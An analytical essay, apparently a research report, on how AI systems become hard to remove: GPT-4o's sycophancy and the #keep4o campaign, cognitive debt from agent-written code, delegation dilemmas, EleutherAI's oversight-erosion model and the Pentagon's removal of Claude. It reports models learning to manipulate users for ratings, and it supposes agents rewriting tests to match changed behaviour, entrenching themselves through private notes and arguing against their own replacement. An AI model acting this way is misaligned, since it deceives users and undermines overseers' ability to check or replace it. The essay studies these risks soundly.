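Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users in an A/B test preferred the responses of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI's other tests looked good, and none of its release checks measured sycophancy. It released HH on April 25.

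Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. It concluded that several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted, since its written rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy.

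HH fits poorly with the idea that approval protects a system. It won the A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week, partly because its flattery was so obvious. OpenAI's return to GG, an update from late March, is more worrying. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI kept it in use despite the known fault because it didn't want to lose those gains. No one had yet campaigned to keep GG.

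### What a model learns from ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced this problem in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

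An A/B test could easily miss that. Suppose 60% of users approve of a model's answers, and manipulation then raises approval among the susceptible 2% to 100%. Overall approval rises to 60.8%, which looks like a slight improvement. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other AI models to filter out bad responses. This helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

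Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The last figure is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean most posts were false. The misbehavior appeared even when the models were told to stay truthful.

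Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but real users' ratings have a related flaw. In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might disempower users by distorting what they believed, valued or did. Only about one in 1,300 had the potential to seriously distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 the user's actions. But users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than others.

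Users' ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgments, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. A developer could therefore avoid rewarding some bad advice by waiting to see how it turned out before counting the rating. Waiting wouldn't help with a false belief that the user still holds.

### Why people come back

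Developers also look at whether people return. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also come back to things that do them no good. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of benefit, although the study doesn't show that it caused these outcomes, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

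Companion apps are the clearest case of software that discourages people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The companion responded to roughly four in ten with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, tactics like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to drop the app. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics, so a company can evidently sell a companion without them.

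Flattery may hold people for longer than guilt does, because they have less reason to resent it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a "trust trap" in which a person keeps relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both lose touch with their surroundings. In their model, the chance that someone uses the assistant is

exp(−γd²),

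where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of those values, and γ is how strongly disagreement puts people off. The benefit they get from acting on their own values is

exp(−βD²),

where D is how far those values are from the ones that would serve them best in their circumstances, and β is how much a poor fit costs them. Set γ and β to 1. If the person and the assistant are 0.1 apart, the person uses it 99% of the time. If both are about 1.5 away from the values that would serve the person best, the benefit is only about a tenth of what it could be, and use stays at 99%.

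The trap follows from the model's assumption that use depends on agreement and not on results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant's capability would also matter. A freight company that was losing customers would eventually check whether its agent was at fault, however agreeable the agent was. Someone who uses a chatbot for companionship or personal advice may get no comparable sign that it is serving them badly.

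### Removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o with no deprecation period, as Willison (2025) pointed out. Users protested within hours. Altman soon announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, he promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

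GPT-5 was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer for people in distress. But in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from its supporters had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was higher. This time OpenAI didn't relent, although more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Small also reports that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death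 lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, OODA Loop's summary of a press report, cites sources who said the company dropped the model partly because it had struggled to contain the potential for harm.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal, but fell well short of entrenching it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days from GPT-4o's release until GPT-5 replaced it as the default, and 641 until its retirement from ChatGPT. The protest therefore kept the model available for about 190 more days, and only to paying users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of early reactions to the switch, had raised the possibility that developers might keep systems like this for longer than is technically optimal.

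OpenAI gave way to protests against withdrawing GPT-4o the first time but not the second, in February 2026, when posts under the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, reached their highest level. The number of protesters therefore doesn't explain the difference. By February, the company had warmer successors to offer, few users left on GPT-4o, and lawsuits to worry about.

GPT-4o's manner may have continued after its withdrawal, because OpenAI made later models warmer when people missed that quality in GPT-5. Warmth isn't sycophancy, and OpenAI had added tests for sycophancy by then, so this could have been a harmless improvement. But a developer that responds to complaints about a withdrawal by making the successor more like the old system could also keep a fault. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate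 the model themselves.

### What users thought they were losing

If users wanted GPT-4o because it was good for them, their protest was sensible and OpenAI's hesitation was good customer service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% a personal attachment to it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow".

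Wu's study covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with enough content to analyze included a reason for keeping the model or objecting to changes, and Wu counted up to two reasons per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
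| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history | 11% |

Both samples consist of people who cared enough to post, often repeatedly, so they are good evidence of what campaigners valued but weak evidence of what the average user valued. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from 381. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into categories.

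*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss", but the two can overlap. One user quoted in the OODA Loop summary says that GPT-4o helped him cope with chronic pain and prompted him to repair his relationship with his parents. He may well be grieving and also be right that he has lost something useful.

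OpenAI's handling of the removal probably also made the model harder to withdraw. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The 52% figure is rough because only 31 posts used such strong language. People who object to losing a choice without warning may be reacting more to the company's decision than to anything the model did.

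### Whether GPT-4o helped write its own defense

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in August 2025 that he had received quite a few messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and that many were "clearly written by 4o" (reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Roon was not a neutral witness, since he later called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. But his observation is plausible, because people who talk to a chatbot every day are likely to use it to write their messages.

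*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay by Adele Lopez, goes further and says GPT-4o inspired the campaign. Lopez searched Reddit for users who had begun posting on behalf of an AI "persona", a character the model adopts in conversation. She recorded 115 cases, most of which started with GPT-4o, and guesses that there are thousands more. These users posted manifestos, calls for AI rights, and prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez traces the surge in cases to the late March 2025 update, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH.

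These cases are anecdotal, and readers of the essay disputed how much the model was responsible. One argued that the impulse came from the humans and that the model amplified their ideas and repeated them back. *Persona Parasitology* separates a persona's intent from how well its pattern spreads, which seems the better way to think about this. A persona that happens to ask its user to post about it will appear online more often than one that doesn't, regardless of intent.

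Whether GPT-4o helped entrench itself depends partly on who raised the subject of its retirement. A user who decides to protest and asks GPT-4o to draft the letter is using it as a writing tool, much as OpenAI did when it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy for the GPT-5 launch. The model would have contributed to its own defense if it had brought up its retirement unprompted, persuaded an undecided user to object, or made the letter more insistent than the user had asked. Public posts can't show whether it did any of these things. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in the sample, and Wu categorized posts by what they argue, not by who wrote them. The private conversations behind the letters would be much better evidence, but OpenAI controls access to them.

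### The model's conduct or the company's aims

OpenAI had its own reasons for most of what happened. It tracked daily return visits, added user ratings to the training, and released HH despite its staff's doubts. It brought GPT-4o back as a benefit for paying customers. A supporter of the lock-in view could say that OpenAI successfully trained a product to bring people back.

The events of August 2025 are hard to reconcile with that account, because customers' attachment to GPT-4o worked against OpenAI's commercial interest in moving them to GPT-5. OpenAI also hadn't asked for sycophancy, and it withdrew the HH version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the problem. So part of the difficulty of removing GPT-4o seems to have come from behavior that OpenAI had rewarded unintentionally. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large that part was, because users also missed GPT-4o for its usefulness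 and resented losing it without notice.

A developer could use the A/B tests it already runs to measure whether training for approval makes a system harder to withdraw. Suppose it trains two versions that are equally accurate and helpful, one with user ratings as a reward signal and one without, and assigns each to a random group of users for three months. It then tells both groups that the same successor will replace their version. If 5% of the first group object and 2% of the second, training on ratings accounts for the other three percentage points, since the company, the price and the notice were identical. The developer should also check how both groups are doing, because users of the version trained on ratings may have a good reason to object more, which is that it helped them more.

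To test whether the model argues against being replaced, the developer could have undecided users in each group discuss the replacement with a chatbot before they respond. Half would talk to the outgoing version and half to an unrelated model. If those who talked to the outgoing version objected more often, its advocacy would be the likely cause.

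## Code and workflows that only AI agents can maintain

A company can become dependent on an AI agent without ever deciding to. The freight company could dislike its scheduling agent and still be unable to remove it, because the agent wrote the scheduling software and no employee knows how it works. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, campaigned to keep it because they liked it.

AI developers have probably delegated the most coding to AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock market prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Between July and September, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If reading a colleague's daily output took 20 minutes in 2024, it would now take more than 15 hours.

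Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review Claude's work, so the 90% figure isn't the share of code that nobody there understands. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an updated version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic doesn't expect that it could safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The company therefore treats human understanding as necessary for safety, while its code grows much faster than people can read it.

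### Cognitive debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the extra work that hurried code creates later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) distinguishes this from cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Cognitive debt leaves the people responsible for a system without a full understanding of what it does.

A program can have technical debt without cognitive debt, or the reverse. The author of a messy program may understand it thoroughly, while a team may be unable to explain a tidy program that passes all its tests. An AI agent that cleans up old code can even reduce technical debt while adding to cognitive debt, if it changes the code faster than the team can follow.

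Storey noticed the problem in a team of students who were building a product with AI. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Experienced programmers run into this too. Willison (2026) says he had AI add whole features to his projects and didn't review the code. It worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in the projects and could no longer decide confidently what to do next.

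Storey also describes intent debt, which builds up when nobody records what a system is for or why it works as it does. Suppose the freight agent never books a certain warehouse after 3 p.m. Anyone who can read the code will find the rule, but the code may not show whether it exists because the warehouse closes its dock at that hour or because one truck had to wait there two years ago. Storey warns that such reasons can be impossible to recover later.

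Some programmers reply that this is just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, and accepts that nobody has ever understood the whole of a large system. But AI produces new code so quickly that even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately to keep up with it, which a company under pressure to delegate will find hard to justify.

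### How the work comes to depend on agents

Staff can lose the ability to maintain code simply because an agent writes it faster than they can study it. Suppose the freight agent writes 2,000 lines of code a week and the staff have time to study 1,500. After three years, 78,000 lines remain unread. Even if the agent then stopped writing, the staff would need another year to catch up, assuming they had forgotten nothing.

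Reviewing code used to teach people how it worked. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) notes that senior programmers could once review code faster than junior ones could write it, and that AI has reversed this. Reviewers who fall behind tend to approve whatever looks clean and passes its tests, so the company has a record that someone checked the code even if nobody understood it.

People also leave the reasons for decisions where their colleagues won't see them. When two dispatchers agree to stop sending long trailers to a customer, both remember why. If one of them settles it with an agent instead, the reason stays in a chat history or the agent's memory. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that in 12 of 13 cases they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about business rules and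 system design, so people still pass on the most important reasons.

Writing down instructions for an AI can even preserve knowledge that used to be only in someone's head. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, found that they were turning such knowledge into written standards and background files to guide the AI. New employees can read those files too, if they are stored where people can find them.

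Tests are supposed to catch mistakes even if nobody understands the code, but they do this less reliably when the agent also writes the tests. Osmani describes an AI that changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match. Suppose the company has always counted a delivery as late after 15 minutes, and the freight agent changes this to an hour and updates the tests to match. All the tests would pass, and only someone who knew the 15-minute rule would notice the error.

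These problems can make each other worse. The software consultancy Thoughtworks warns in *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026) that developers who understand a system less well are also worse at directing the AI that changes it, which makes the system even harder to understand. The result can resemble one of Shleifer and Vishny's manager-specific investments, although neither the agent nor its employer intended to make one.

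### How much people understand

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the best-known experiment on how AI use affects coding skills, found that software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned without one. According to Anthropic, with which both researchers are connected, the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, had 35 minutes to build two features and then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. Those with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

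Participants who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who handed it the work.

| How participants used the AI | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
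| Asked the AI a question or two, then delegated all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what participants would have known after a year of using the library at work.

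In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), each of 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Errors found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
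| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Written by someone or something else | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

So using AI left people with some understanding of the code, though less than they got from writing it themselves. On tasks this small, it also saved time overall, since the chatbot cut about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search. But participants didn't noticeably spend that time on extra checking. More than half rated their understanding of both programs the same, which suggests that people may not notice how much they have missed.

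People may understand less of their code as they hand over more of the work. Oertel and colleagues cite Balepur and colleagues' study of 54 students, in which those who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their code than those who used a chatbot. They also cite a smaller study that found no major difference in understanding between people working with AI and without it.

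None of this shows that agent-written code is harder to maintain than human code of the same quality. The closest evidence is an experiment by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in which coding agents did worse when building on their own earlier changes, mainly because those changes were already broken. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), software professionals reported large productivity gains, but in teams without good safeguards, extra review work and late discovery of faults often cancelled out those gains. One blamed the amount of code, which the team would never have written by hand. That is a reason to generate less code, even if every line is easy to read.

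### Going back to working without AI

People who can still do a job without AI may not want to. METR (2026) found this by accident while trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It paid 57 developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

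METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, though it thinks the main reason was that developers expected AI to save them a lot of time. These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so the study is evidence of reluctance to work without AI rather than lost ability. Reluctance still matters, because if the freight company asked its remaining dispatchers to build schedules by hand again, it might have to pay them more or lose them.

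People's skills can also fade. In the study of doctors using AI support, their unaided tumour detection fell after a few months. One Anthropic employee quoted by The Decoder hadn't written any code for about five months. The evidence on whether such breaks do lasting harm is mixed, partly because most experiments test people who are learning a skill rather than people who already have it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds, with AI available only in the second. Those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute in the last round, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI didn't necessarily cause the gap. People's results with AI also overstated how well they did without it afterwards, which is more worrying for an employer who sees only the assisted results.

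*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) collects conflicting results on how AI help affects people's later performance. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance at the time but worsened it afterwards, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in an experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest gain that mostly lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had the AI write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

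*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar split among 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite contests. The freight company's dispatchers receive finished schedules and have little reason to ask how the agent made them. On this evidence, their kind of AI use is the most likely to make people lose their skills.

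### Using AI to recover understanding

AI can also work out what existing software does. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. The freight company's task would be easier in one way because it already has the source code.

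This is strong evidence against the idea that obscure code ties a company to the agent that wrote it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that rebuilding games suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. A rival model could likewise rewrite the freight company's scheduler in a simpler form, and the company could run both versions on three years of past loads to see whether the schedules match.

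A perfect match would copy the old agent's faults, and it wouldn't recover the reason for the 3 p.m. rule if nobody had written it down. Employees who couldn't follow the old code would still have to learn the new version, although a simpler one should take less time.

Because code is now easy to generate, Storey suggests that teams learn how a feature works by having an agent rebuild it with a different design or different tests. She is more doubtful about letting AI write all the explanations, because a company can end up with good documents that nobody has learned from. Her prototype in *Cognitive Tours* (2026) therefore has AI suggest stops on a guided tour of a program, while people choose the stops and explain how they connect.

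People may not need to study every part, either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that shared team conventions give developers another way to understand code they haven't fully checked. If the freight agent always stored customers' rules in the same kind of table, a programmer who knew one part of the system could make sense of the rest.

A more radical reply is that people don't need to understand the code at all, since managers have always relied on staff whose work they couldn't do themselves. Storey treats the question as open. The comparison between agents and staff works well if the agent is aligned or if someone independent can check its results. If a company suspects that its agent is misaligned, it has to understand enough of the agent's work to tell whether it is.

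### Two designs for one spreadsheet

The freight company's dispatchers keep a shared spreadsheet of details about customers, such as which docks close early and which gates are too narrow for a long trailer. The spreadsheet is often out of date, and two dispatchers once overwrote each other's changes. The agent proposes keeping this information in its own notes, which it can update after every delivery.

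Suppose the company now has 60 late deliveries a month, and the agent's notes would reduce that to 40. If the agent instead kept a plain table that dispatchers and other programs could read, the company would have 42, because the table would hold less detail.

An honest agent told to reduce late deliveries would choose its own notes. An agent that wanted to make itself hard to replace would do the same, and it could give the same true reasons. The operations director sees late deliveries fall by a third and has no reason to ask about the table. A year later the spreadsheet is useless, and only the agent knows which gates are too narrow.

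The company could have kept a record that anyone could use if it had accepted two more late deliveries a month. Many companies would accept that, but nobody gave this one the choice. The director could have asked the agent for the best design that a dispatcher or a rival model could take over, and for an estimate of how many deliveries would be late under it. If the agent had predicted 55 late deliveries with the table and a trial had then produced 42, she would have had some reason to suspect the agent, though it might only have made a bad forecast.

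### This agent, this model or AI in general

How hard it is to replace the agent depends on what takes its place.

| What the company relies on | A new copy of the same model | Another developer's model | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large amount of clear code | Can take over | Can take over | Has too much to read |
| Notes in the agent's shorthand | Can probably use them | May misread them | Probably can't use them |
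| Reasons that nobody recorded | Has to guess | Has to guess | Has to guess, unless a colleague remembers |
| Skill at scheduling by hand | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Needs training and practice |

Only the shorthand gives the current agent or its model much of an advantage over rivals, and that advantage depends on whether the company can export the notes. Too much code and too little practice make it harder to hand the work back to people, but they don't stop another AI system from taking over the work. Nearly all the experiments measure what people understand or can do, so they are much stronger evidence that AI in general is becoming entrenched than that any particular agent is.

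The freight company could probably replace a misaligned agent with another developer's model. It would then want to know whether the new agent turned down awkward loads as the old one had. If none of its employees could read the code or judge a schedule, it would have to ask another AI system.

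## Whether institutions can take autonomy back once they have granted it

An institution can usually take autonomy back from an AI system if it is willing to accept the disadvantages, which are greater when its competitors keep delegating. The freight company could go back to requiring a dispatcher's approval for every load tomorrow, but its shippers would wait eleven minutes for an answer that a rival carrier gives in one minute.

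### Why everyone may delegate too much

Suppose two carriers compete, and each earns $300,000 a year while both check their AI agents' schedules. If one stops checking, it undercuts the other and earns $400,000, while the careful carrier earns $100,000. If both stop, prices fall, mistakes drive some shippers away, and each earns $200,000. Each carrier earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop, and each earns $100,000 less than when both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people face one whenever they decide how carefully to check an AI's work.

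Hila combines this with a theory of lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur. Arthur showed that an inferior technology can beat a better one because each new user makes it more attractive to the next, for instance through shared know-how. Hila keeps that effect but lets the quality of the results change as more people delegate. The value of delegating is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of users who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort they cost, and r is the gain from each user who does the same. Quality may rise at first. Past some threshold it falls, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the results.

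Hila gives no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the trap. Suppose there are 100 carriers and r is 0.1. For carriers that delegate, C is 1, and quality starts at 100 and falls by 0.35 with each carrier that delegates. Carriers that check get a steady quality of 98 but put in 1.4 times the effort. Their result is worth 70 (98 / 1.4), plus 0.1 for each carrier that also checks.

| Carriers that delegate | Value to each carrier that delegates | Value to each carrier that checks |
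|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 |
| 1 | 99.75 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 75 |
| 99 | 75.25 | 70.1 |
| 100 | 75 | – |

A carrier always does better by delegating than by checking, yet the carriers end up with 75 each when they could have had 80. If only one carrier goes back to checking, it gets just 70.1. If r, the gain from doing what everyone else does, were zero, about 15 carriers would keep checking because their better schedules would be worth the effort. That gain keeps those 15 delegating, and it may exist because shippers' booking software has come to rely on instant answers.

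Hila considers lock-in one of several plausible outcomes. A minority of careful users could persist, or institutions could impose rules on disclosure, record-keeping and audits. Small groups may be able to establish good habits just by talking, but large groups need rules that change what each member gains. The paper is purely theoretical and could be wrong about how delegation affects quality. If AI systems become better at catching each other's errors, results could improve as more carriers delegate, and there would be no trap.

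In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI to a power grid, which a society can't switch off without immense harm, and argue that a military that gave up AI would be outmatched. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think people could lose control through a series of sensible decisions.

### Decisions that nobody is used to making

Companies hand over some decisions that their own staff disagree about. Suppose the freight company's sales manager wants to keep serving remote farms and the operations director wants to drop them. They ask the agent, which recommends dropping the farms in 99 of 100 runs.

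*Behavioural feasible set* examines how far a company can shift such a recommendation. The seller's training limits how far instructions and context can move the model from its usual answers. If the model chooses one option with probability p under neutral wording, then making the other option equally likely requires a shift of at least

½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))].

This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99%, and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. A company whose priorities have changed may therefore be unable to get a different recommendation, however it words the request.

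The paper tested this with 20 decisions, each between two options. A version of Meta's Llama trained toward its developer's chosen values was much less able to change its recommendation than the version without that training, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Some rigidity is useful, since a company wouldn't want an agent that approved overloaded trucks whenever business was slow.

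The managers can still overrule the agent, but the paper draws on an older distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. If the two managers settle every dispute by asking the agent, they may also get out of practice at arguing their cases and finding a compromise. This loss of skill is plausible but untested, because the experiments tested models, not companies. If it happened, the company could take back the right to decide and still make poor decisions for a while.

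### Oversight that falls behind gradually

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has modeled what could happen when developers depend on AI to oversee AI. The model covers the work AI systems do to build their successors. Some of this work is uncooperative, meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

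In a simplified version, q is the uncooperative share of the work, k is the rate of leakage, and O is the share of the problems that developers have found and fixed. The uncooperative share of new work is then

(1 − O)[k(1 − q) + q].

The first term in the brackets is new leakage, and the second is uncooperative systems passing on their behavior. If k is 4%, q settles at about 9% when developers fix 30% of the problems and at about 26% when they fix only 10%. In the full model, uncooperative systems also develop ways to evade monitoring, so a rise in q lowers O, which raises q further.

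Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It passes 10%, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much to AI development as people do. Halving the leakage or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would keep the share just below 10%.

In this model, developers lose control without any single moment of handover, so if they waited for an obvious point at which to take autonomy back, they would never reach one. They would usually see more misbehavior on a bad path than on a good one, but EleutherAI found that every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same.

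These estimates are very uncertain, and EleutherAI counts all misbehavior as the kind that passes itself on, which it accepts isn't true today. The model also holds policy fixed, so it can show what happens if developers don't respond, but not whether they would.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026, the US military had to stop using Claude, an Anthropic AI model it depended on. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them until early 2026, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It was also part of Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence and helping the military choose targets. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military was using it in its campaign in Iran.

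The Pentagon seems not to have noticed how much it depended on Claude until January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in a US raid on Venezuela. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that the software might refuse to work in the next operation. Fortune (2026) reports that he recalled a "whoa moment" among the leadership when he explained that they had no alternative supplier.

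Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which meant by September 2.

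The Pentagon could not realistically replace Anthropic's AI immediately, although Hegseth had suggested that it must. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) quotes a source who said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. On March 17, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports.

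Much of the delay came from the security approval that Claude's replacements needed. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its successor made different ones.

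Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 10. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was hardly neutral, said Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, about a month after the deadline. Citing the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

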